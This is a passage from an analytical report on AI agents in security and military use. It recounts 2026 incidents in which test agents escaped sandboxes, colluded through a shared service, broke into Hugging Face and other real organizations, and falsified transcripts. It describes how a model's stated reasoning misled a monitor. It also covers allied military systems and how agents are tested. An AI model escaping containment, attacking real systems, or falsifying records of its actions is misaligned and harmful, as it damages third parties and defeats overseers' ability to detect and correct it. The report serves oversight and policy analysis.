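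Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their task started to look for ways to cheat.

Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another then found that they could leave messages in the package service, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because the three investigators, from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

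The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They then used logins left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets there, gained administrator-level access to a group of connected machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code in one server process to having administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said they had also used four accounts on four other services.

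Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the break-in earlier that week, at most five days after it began. The company found no tampering with public models and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. It later found no sign of bulk theft from its databases. However, Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a search of the available logs cannot prove that no data left the company's systems.

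OpenAI took longer to discover that its own agents were responsible, even though it had received several warnings:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | The package service fails late on July 4; the next day, staff find that agents had taken administrative control of it |
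| July 7 | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| July 8 | Agents find another way to the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in |

The last alert came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, not from the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after July 13, OpenAI might have needed Hugging Face to tell it what they had done.

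Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed with headlines that described the agents as rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him as saying of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He seems right about the goal, since the agents were still trying to pass their test. His account is less convincing about the limits on their actions, because Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack after writing that it was outside their assigned task.

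The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two investigations may have examined different records. Either way, an organization that wants to audit an agent should keep the logs somewhere the agent can't write to.

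### The other 2026 incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and Anthropic found that Claude had also broken into real organizations. Claude had been playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but Irregular, an outside testing company, had supplied an environment that was connected by mistake, so Claude didn't have to escape it to reach real networks.

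The table compares these cases with two others. One also took place in an Irregular environment, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the other.

| Incident | Internet access | What the agents reached | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, four incidents from January 2026 | Open by mistake | Systems of several real organizations | Anthropic, up to about seven months later |
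| OpenAI models at Irregular | Open by mistake | One real website and credentials for running it | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29; the delay is not public |
| Claude and OpenAI models at AISI, July 25–28 | Open on purpose, for downloading tools | Public code-sharing and other online services, and real people | AISI, after about three days |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three Claude incidents. In one, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real one. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. The software was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged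 to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. It found the fourth incident in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organizations' systems in January after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't. A way to give up and report failure might have prevented the break-ins.

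Irregular supplied both of the competing developers, and its mistake led to nearly the same accident at each. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models also attacked a real website because the site had the same name as a fictional target.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm and contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it.

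Willison, a software developer, is not at all surprised that agents given an open internet connection and no filters attacked real targets. OpenAI notes, however, that AISI's prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. The prompt did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI also found that a faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although others broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

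Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21 percent. In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rates are not directly comparable because the models and definitions differed, and many of Anthropic's runs probably gave Claude no reason to look outside the exercise. But they suggest that a low failure rate on ordinary tasks may not hold when a task is hard and the network is open.

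Anthropic made another disclosure in October, again from testing, which Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. METR (2026) had found no evidence in an initial scan that agents hacked anyone during its own tests.

### Whether the models recognized real targets

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was simulated. It changed its mind after searching 481 million transcripts and running experiments on the original incidents.

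In a later assessment, Anthropic concludes that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they kept going when their actions could do harm. Mythos 5, the worst of them, repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, but separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to call it real. When researchers strengthened that evidence in the transcript, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

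The research model decided to stop its attack, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued most of the time. Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was real, attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the test was a simulation, a model that said so was correct, and the 30 percent may overstate how often the newer models would do this to a real company. That rate is still far too high to rely on a model's judgment as the main safeguard.

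### How well agents can attack

AISI tests agents on practice networks. One test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human professional about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A month later a newer version finished it in six of ten, according to AISI results quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a practice network with industrial equipment, which no model had completed before.

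Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 26 to 88 percent, so part of the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. The completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had completed it.

These practice networks also had nobody defending them, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. It plans to test later models on networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

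The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that AI agents can get past a working company's defenses, but weak evidence that they can do so quietly. The company's monitoring caught the agents, though only after they had gained administrative access. They were also conspicuous. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. That may be acceptable for a quick theft, but it would ruin an operation that has to stay hidden in an adversary's network for months.

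### What carries over to military networks

Military networks are more divided than the ones in these incidents. SIPRNet has no ordinary connection to the internet, so an agent on it could not use an exposed login to get online. Files that move between classification levels normally pass through dedicated equipment that checks them, which should be much harder to get through than a shared package service.

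OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection either, but the agents got out through a service that OpenAI had provided for convenience. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) warns that blocking ordinary internet traffic does not close every path out of a system. Military networks also need update servers, shared storage and central logs, and an agent could use any of them to reach machines it should not access. The risk is greatest on unclassified networks, which connect to the internet and host most of the military's agents today. OpenAI's agents also shared one login for the package service. Separate accounts, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend, would have made it easier to see what each agent was doing and to shut one off.

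The military also watches its networks closely, but monitoring can fail even when the alarms work, as it did at OpenAI. On June 27, staff there correctly traced suspicious activity to a hacking test, which made it seem harmless. Army Cyber Command could easily make the same mistake, because its red team agents are supposed to behave like intruders and its hunting agents search large numbers of computers. Someone who answers an alert about either might conclude that the agent is just doing its job. To avoid this, the command could give each agent a list of permitted systems and have conventional software disconnect it as soon as it tries to reach anything else.

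Speed is also a problem, because OpenAI's agents could have done all their spreading through Hugging Face between two of Task Force Lexington's daily check-ins. AISI's experience is more encouraging, since its staff contained the activity within an hour of learning about it. This suggests a good stop procedure works if the problem is detected in time.

AI monitors can help detect break-ins, but a model's written reasoning can mislead monitors that rely on it. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would have caught the behavior in its incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A monitor that checks only which machines an agent contacts would not be misled in this way.

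How much of this applies to a military agent depends on its role. The agents in these incidents had instructions to attack, ran without the filters in public products, and in OpenAI's case relied mainly on a model trained to be unusually persistent. A GenAI.mil agent that drafts reports has none of those features, so the incidents are weak evidence of how it would behave. OpenAI reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions from its public products. That result is preliminary, but it fits the view that an agent's setup greatly affects its behavior.

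An attack agent such as ECHOTRIBBLE would be much more like the test agents. It would need a model that doesn't refuse to hack and that keeps trying when its first approach fails. The military also trains on practice networks built to look real, so an agent that moved from one of these to a live network might treat real systems as part of an exercise, as Claude did. The Army's reluctance to use frontier models reduces this risk only somewhat, because Claude got into real companies through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

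Safeguards cause a different problem for defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This supports Army Cyber Command's preference for models it can run itself, and Brig. Gen. Novotny's openness to Chinese ones. A unit that waits until an intrusion to test which models can analyze its logs could lose the hours in which an agent does most of its damage.

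## Agents in allied armed forces

US allies are adopting AI for many of the same jobs as the Pentagon, but there is much less evidence that they use agents than that the Pentagon does. The NATO, British and French systems described below mostly gather data, draft text and recommend options, which puts them at level 1 or 2. The clearest examples of allied agents come from exercises in November 2026. Britain's published plans include software that would redirect drones and pass data to other countries, apparently without a person approving each step.

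The levels in this table are inferences from published descriptions of each system.

| System | Status | What it does or would do | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Maven Smart System | In use on NATO's classified network | Combines data, runs applications that staff build, helps run exercises | 1–2 |
| OpenAI's cyber models at NATO | In use | Review software, investigate suspicious activity, test fixes | 1–2 |
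| Agents at Crossed Swords | Exercise, November 2026 | Cyber operations | Unclear |
| ASGARD (UK) | In trials with troops | Finds and ranks targets, suggests weapons | 2 |
| Digital Targeting Web (UK) | First parts due in 2026 | Would redirect drones and share data with allies | 4, if built as described |
| Mistral's models (France) | Agreement since December 2025 | Assistants, document tools, custom agents | 1–2 for the assistants |
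| Delta (Ukraine) | In use in combat | Combines data, helps direct strikes | Not described as an agent |

### NATO's Maven

NATO's communications and IT agency, NCIA, bought the alliance its own version of Palantir's targeting platform in March 2025, according to the agency's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The platform is for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the software met all the command's requirements on June 22, 2026, and that NATO's security board cleared it for the classified network. Col. Arnel David, the US Army officer in charge of the program, said it could now support "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities".

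By November, everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it, and NATO expected to extend it to the rest of the organization, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. The title refers to David's complaint about mid-ranking officers who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint".

David's team had connected 15 systems to the platform in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. A system may contain several data sources, but NATO's version probably still draws on far fewer than the 179 that US Central Command's uses. Each user's access to data depends on their identity and need to know. Staff had also built just under 50 applications, and David expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year. An application could be anything from a map filter to an agent, so it is hard to tell from these figures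 how many agents NATO has.

The best evidence of automation comes from an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence 2026. The commander of the Joint Warfare Centre said the platform "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". Exercise staff normally write the events of a scenario and decide how the enemy reacts. The software can change the simulated battle but not move real units. The centre gives no measure of how well the automation worked.

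In November, David led an AI wargame at Oxford Brookes University in England. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* presents it as training for agents. A wargame is a sensible place to start, because a bad decision only means running the game again. But success there would be weak evidence of how agents would perform in real operations, since IFPV's results changed so much with the choice of opponent.

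David also told the AFCEA conference that the team was connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", in which one country's sensor could find a target for another country's weapon. Whether that gives the software operational access depends on who has to approve the strike. NATO members keep the final say over their own forces, and in coalition air campaigns a national representative, the "red card holder", can refuse a target. Even if an agent produced options in seconds, a strike would still have to wait for national approval, unless governments had approved certain kinds of target in advance. A moving target could escape during the wait, but someone outside the main chain of command would also have a chance to catch a mistake.

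### ASGARD and the Digital Targeting Web

The British Army's ASGARD does a similar job to Maven. *British Army's Asgard C2 and targeting network revealed* (Rozouvan) describes a system that uses AI to identify and rank targets reported by drones, radar or soldiers, and then suggests weapons. The UK government calls this targeting and decision support. The Army first tried ASGARD in Estonia in 2025. In May 2026, a headquarters in a London Underground station used it to direct units in Estonia. In November, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reported that a ground robot had fed targets into ASGARD in Kenya. The manufacturer says this made the process from detection to strike ten times faster.

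Gen. Roly Walker, the head of the British Army, said in June that planning for a corps, a force of tens of thousands of soldiers, used to take 72 hours and could now take one hour, according to InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story. The 36 percent saving that Scale AI advertises would cut 72 hours only to about 46. Walker may have meant the time the software needs, or the time to revise an existing plan. Either way, the figure doesn't show whether a one-hour plan is as good as a three-day one.

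Walker also said that a corps could strike ten times as many targets a day, limited only by its ammunition. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each target would get a tenth of the attention. The London headquarters processed about 10 terabytes of data a day, far more than its staff could look at, so they relied heavily on the software to choose what they saw. ASGARD fits level 2, but a person who approves its suggestions may have little independent knowledge of the target.

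ASGARD will feed into the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the British services. Britain's Cyber & Specialist Operations Command leads the work with the defense ministry's procurement group, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A first version is due in 2026 and the full web in 2027. The government announced £1 billion for the web in 2025, and Rozouvan's *UK DIP 2026* reports another £1.8 billion in June 2026. In September 2025, the ministry also formed a partnership with Palantir that covers AI for military planning and targeting.

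The most detailed public account of AI agents in allied armed forces is the UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out what the Ministry of Defence wants from companies. It requires humans to "remain in the loop" and AI to support decisions, not make them. But two of its scenarios include functions that seem to act on their own.

In one, people validate the AI's proposed targets while the AI "dynamically re-tasks drones for continuous surveillance". Redirecting a drone changes a military operation, so this would be level 4 if a person could only watch and intervene. It could also affect people's decisions about targets. Suppose three drones are watching a bridge, a road and a farmhouse. The AI moves the farmhouse drone to follow a convoy, and a family arrives at the farmhouse ten minutes later. An officer who had no part in moving the drone then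 reviews the farmhouse as a target, using a picture of an empty yard that was accurate when it was taken but is now outdated.

In the other scenario, a British carrier group leads targeting for NATO, and data moves between allies "autonomously and dynamically" according to operational need and handling rules. The ministry wants to automate large parts of access control for both people and software, with permissions that depend on time and context. This would help when a ship needs a radar track immediately, but if Britain later withdrew an ally's access, the ally would still know what it had already read.

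It is also unclear who gives the final order in some cases. In one of POST's two hypothetical examples, people at a headquarters confirm that drones are approaching a base and order a jet to shoot them down. The other ends when the system has matched an enemy tank to the best weapon nearby, with no mention of who decides to fire. Presumably a person would, since British policy calls for "meaningful human control".

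### OpenAI's models and the Crossed Swords exercise

NATO's cyber defenders use commercial frontier models, which the US Army's Task Force Lexington deliberately avoided. OpenAI provides the models through Daybreak, a program for vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month.

A program with a million lines of code might come to about 10 million tokens, so 300 billion tokens would be enough to read 30,000 such programs once. A model can do this at level 1, so the token count isn't evidence that agents are acting on NATO's networks.

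The EU's cyber agency, which also has access, has used OpenAI's models for similar work and found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). A wider review used several companies' models to check 27 software projects, and maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 problems reported. That review covered source code, not live systems, so the models' mistakes couldn't interrupt anyone's work.

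Agents had a larger role at Crossed Swords, an exercise that NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia ran from November 2 to 6. Participants used Daybreak to build, deploy and evaluate agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, also reports that NATO operators deployed agents. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, says the training was for offensive operations. OpenAI presents Daybreak as a defensive program. The two descriptions could both be accurate if participants attacked practice systems to learn how to defend real ones. But an agent that can break into a practice network has much of the skill it would need to attack a real one, so its network connections and permissions would matter more than whether OpenAI calls the program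 defensive.

### France and Mistral

France is trying to rely on a French supplier. In December 2025 its defense ministry reached a framework agreement with the Paris company Mistral. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, supervises the agreement, which lets the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use Mistral's models. The software will run on France's own infrastructure, according to *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026).

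Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* lists assistants, document-processing tools and custom agents among the products on offer. A framework agreement allows an organization to order products, so the list is not evidence that any French unit has a custom agent.

The evidence that AMIAD wants to build its own agents is slightly better. Its job notice *Ingénieur en IA agentique* seeks an engineer to assemble software components for agents, in a team that works on information systems, notably cybersecurity. The notice is evidence of an intention and some money for a salary, but not of an agent on a live network. France has also tested an AI-powered command system called Arcadia in a NATO exercise, as an alternative to Maven.

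### Data that may not cross a border

In an alliance, each country decides which of its reports the others may read. An agent that combines those reports can break these rules even if no one attacks it. Suppose a British officer asks an agent to summarize 20 reports about a port, of which 19 are open to all of NATO and one is for British eyes only. The officer is allowed to read all 20, but a summary that uses all of them may reveal British-only information if it is shared with other allies. The agent could label the summary British-only, but then the officer couldn't share it with a Dutch colleague. If the agent left out the restricted report instead, the summary might omit an important warning.

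The UK government has asked companies how to keep handling restrictions attached to data after software turns it into intelligence, which it lists as an unsolved problem. A partial solution is to make two summaries, one from all the reports and one from only the 19 that can be shared. Ordinary software should select those 19 and pass only them to the model for the second summary, because a model given secret material might include some of it.

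Older military links avoid part of this problem by sharing very little. ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal*, from a European foreign policy think tank, explains that Link 16, NATO's standard data link, sends processed tracks instead of raw radar echoes. Each system discards echoes it can't identify, although two faint echoes together might reveal a drone. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a drone is in a certain patch of sky, and that a faint echo is ten times as likely if a drone is there as if it isn't. One radar's echo raises the chance to about 9 percent, which an operator might reasonably ignore. Independent echoes from two radars raise it to about 50 percent. If each radar discards its echo before sharing data, no agent at headquarters can combine them.

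Ukraine's Delta system collects raw data from across the armed forces, which ECFR considers its main advantage over European systems. According to POST, Ukraine's digital ministry said that Delta supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. That is strong evidence for shared data but not for agents, since people can still make all the decisions in a system that shows everyone the same information. Britain gained access to Ukrainian combat sensor data in August 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *UK gains access to Ukraine's combat sensor data*). Eight countries have tested a Thales-led EU project to link battlefield sensors (Ruitenberg, 2026, *EU project to link battlefield sensors advances after 8-nation live test*).

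Countries often have good reason to withhold raw data, which can reveal how well a sensor works. But sharing only conclusions makes it harder to notice when two allies' reports rely on the same outdated record, a possible cause of the Minab strike. An agent would probably miss this too, unless each report named its original source.

### Who controls the software

A country can keep its data on a national network without fully controlling the software there. NATO and Germany both ordered air-gapped cloud systems from Google in 2025. The air gap should keep Google from reading the data or switching the system off remotely, but the customers still need Google's updates.

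US export law can also restrict how an ally uses its own weapons. When Britain and France gave Ukraine cruise missiles, the mission-planning software and data fell under US arms-export rules. ECFR says strikes inside Russia therefore needed US approval, which Ukraine initially lacked. An agent that planned such strikes with US software could face the same limit, whatever permissions the allied headquarters had given it.

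NATO leaders agreed at their 2026 summit in Ankara to develop a shared warfighting cloud and AI models that work together. ECFR wants the source code open to all participating governments and a multinational body to manage it. Open code would let allies inspect the permission checks, which are probably the most important part of an agent's safeguards. It would help less with the language model, because nobody can predict the model's behavior by reading its code.

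*Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research center ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States. It notes that Europeans had assumed the American systems they bought would follow NATO's agreed principles, but that the Pentagon now puts more weight on speed.

The allies already have some choice of model in NATO's Maven, which can run Mistral's models as well as Meta's. Replacing the platform would be much harder. The Dutch parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude while keeping Maven, so two years seems short for replacing a platform, its data connections and everything that staff have built on it.

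## Rules, testing and audits of military agents

No single US rule covers every military AI agent. The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons and exempts cyber tools, so it leaves out almost all the agents described so far. Those agents fall under more general rules on accounts, networks and testing, few of which deal with agents specifically. Agents are harder to test than assistants. In February 2026, the Pentagon division that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

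### Directive 3000.09 and its exemptions

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so a weapon that fires by itself while an operator watches (level 4) can comply. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist.

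The directive requires realistic testing, including against an adversary that adapts. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request the operator's input. Three senior officials must approve autonomous weapons, apart from certain defensive and non-lethal ones, before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if later changes to its algorithms take it outside what the officials approved. A similar rule for agents could make major model changes very slow, but Hegseth wants new models available within 30 days of release.

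But the directive exempts cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. The table shows how those exemptions apply to some of the agents in earlier sections.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil agents and planning tools | No | They are not weapon systems |
| Agent Network | Probably not | It proposes targets but does not fire at them |
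| IRON | No | It is a cyber capability |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | No | It is a cyber capability |

The entry for Agent Network is open to dispute. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software of a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's testing rules would then apply to the software, which would be a gain, but it probably wouldn't need senior review, because weapons that engage only targets a person has selected count as semi-autonomous and are exempt from that review.

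The exemption for cyber tools covers a program that wipes a foreign server as fully as one that blocks an address at a firewall. There is a reasonable case for exempting some cyber tools, since blocking an address is hardly a use of force, and three senior officials could not review every update to software that changes weekly.

The 2023 text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and there still seems to be no public report of a new version, so the cyber exemption appears to remain in force.

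### Other orders, guidance and laws

The June memorandum covers much more than weapons. It ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days. It also replaced a Biden-era memorandum whose companion framework had barred some uses of AI outright.

Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". An agent that acts by itself while a person watches would meet that definition, and an agent whose mistakes people find and correct the next morning might also meet it.

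Another clause tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Its main purpose is to keep vendors from cutting off the military, but it could also help testers. If contracts enforce this, a vendor can't quietly replace the model inside an agent that the military has already tested.

The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction in effect since July 15, sets responsibilities and procedures specifically for testing cyber tools, and presumably applies to ECHOTRIBBLE. Testing shows how well software works, but someone still has to decide whether it should attack without a person's approval. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 assigns that decision to named officials.

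The rules on agents' identities and permissions are less developed, and the department's 2026 access guide has none specifically for agents. In September, the Pentagon's chief information officer put guidance on AI-assisted programming into effect (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The guidance matters for agents that write code, but presumably not for one that edits supply records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give much more specific advice on accounts, registries and approvals, but it isn't binding.

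Congress has mostly asked for information. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, requires the defense secretary to tell Congress about such waivers. This has mattered more since January, when Hegseth created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. But the law would not require a notice about ECHOTRIBBLE, because an exempt system doesn't need a waiver. The act also orders the department to form a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models.

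A Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, and both chambers must agree on a text before it can bind the department.

### Why agents are harder to test

To test an assistant, a team can give it 1,000 questions, have experts grade the answers and calculate an error rate. If the model changes, the team can ask the same questions again. This method is imperfect, but the experts are grading text, which has no effect until a person uses it.

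Testers have to grade how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself. A supply agent might correctly report that a brigade has 212 working trucks, but open medical files it didn't need and overwrite a maintenance record while finding out. A test that checks only the number would pass it. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) call the whole chain of tool use, memory and delegation a trajectory, and treat it as the thing to test.

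An agent can follow far too many trajectories for testers to try them all. An agent that has ten tools and uses one at each of eight steps can call them in 100 million different sequences, even before counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Ten thousand test runs would cover at most 0.01% of those sequences.

Testers of other machines manage a similar problem by sampling. They don't fly a new jet at every possible speed, because they can largely predict its behavior at 401 knots from its behavior at 400. With an agent, similar sequences of actions may not have similar results. Backing up a database and then deleting the old copy is routine maintenance, but doing the same two steps in reverse order could destroy the data.

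The same test can also give different results when repeated. A planning agent given identical documents 100 times might recommend the north crossing in 60 runs and the south crossing in 40. A single run would show only one of those recommendations. Even 100 runs only show that the true share for the north crossing is probably between 50 and 69 percent. Both plans may be good, so this variation isn't necessarily a failure, but a commander would want to know how evenly the recommendations were split.

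Agents also change after testing. With a choice of three models and five optional tools, an office could set up one agent in 96 ways. Testing each setup for a week would take almost two years, and all three models would be obsolete by then. An agent with a lasting memory can change even when nobody alters its setup. If an officer told it that a depot's reports were unreliable, it might still discount those reports months later, after the officer has left and the depot has fixed the problem.

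Combining agents adds failures that testing each one separately can't reveal. In one scenario used by Richard and colleagues, a planning agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three others. Each could pass all its own tests, yet the supply agent might send fuel across a bridge while the strike agent proposes destroying it to stop an enemy advance. The agents also report to the planning agent in ordinary prose, so "possibly hostile" in one report could become "hostile" after being summarized twice.

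### What tests can still establish

In August 2026, two months after the department promised "rigorous testing" for Agent Network, Richard and colleagues published their paper on how much confidence existing test methods could justify. They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed a dozen experts. For each practice, they identified what it assumes about the system under test. This gave them eight assumptions in four groups, and they concluded that agents weaken all eight.

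| Group | What testers normally rely on | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can describe the system's behavior, inputs and connections in advance | Agents choose their own sources and may gain tools after certification |
| Stability | Results hold from run to run and month to month | Agents vary between runs, build up memory and may shift their priorities |
| Composability | Parts that work separately also work together | Agents' outputs can conflict or mislead other agents |
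| Supervisability | An operator can understand and control the system | Operators have less time to step in and a poorer idea of what the system is doing |

They conclude that the weak part is the argument that an agent will behave in the field as it did in the test. Tests still produce evidence, and officials can still state what they want it to prove. But an agent could pass every required test, and the department could truthfully announce this, without anyone having good grounds to expect the same behavior in a war.

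The remedy they propose is to claim less. No set of tests could support a statement that the supply agent is "safe and reliable", but tests could support statements such as these:

- With one named model and four named tools, the agent can handle fuel requests for up to 20 units.
- Ordinary software blocks every attempt to change anything outside the supply database.
- Given the same request 500 times, the agent orders within 5 percent of the right amount in at least 480 runs.

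The second is the easiest to establish because it doesn't depend on what the model decides. Establishing the others requires a way to judge a whole trajectory, and Richard and colleagues caution that some of the necessary methods are not mature.

They would also have test evidence expire. An approval might lapse after 90 days, or as soon as someone changes the model, with a named person responsible for renewing it. Aviation and medicine already have comparable arrangements for systems that change or wear out. Directive 3000.09 partly covers this by requiring monitoring to detect when a change in a weapon or its surroundings calls for more testing, but it has no such rule for agents that are not weapons.

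The paper analyzes documents and includes no experiments on agents. Its interviewees came through personal contacts, and classified programs may already have solutions that it could not take into account. It also deliberately does not assess how to test human supervision, partly because an operator can't learn how far to trust a system whose performance keeps shifting. This is a large gap, because a human supervisor is the safeguard officials mention most often.

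Still, the basic argument seems right, and the Claude incidents support it. Claude attacked real companies from test environments that its testers believed were closed, so even the testers' description of them was wrong.

Frequent retesting would take a lot of staff, and the Pentagon has been cutting its independent test office, which evaluates major weapons in realistic conditions. The office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 in 2025 before recovering to 45, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 173 weapons on its oversight list in May 2025 and later dropped 90, some because they were canceled or merged and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. If it added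 none, the number of weapons per authorized post rose from about 1.4 to 1.8. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing if this continued.

That office would never review most agents anyway, because they are not major weapons. The closest thing they have to a central overseer is the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO).

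### The audit of responsible AI

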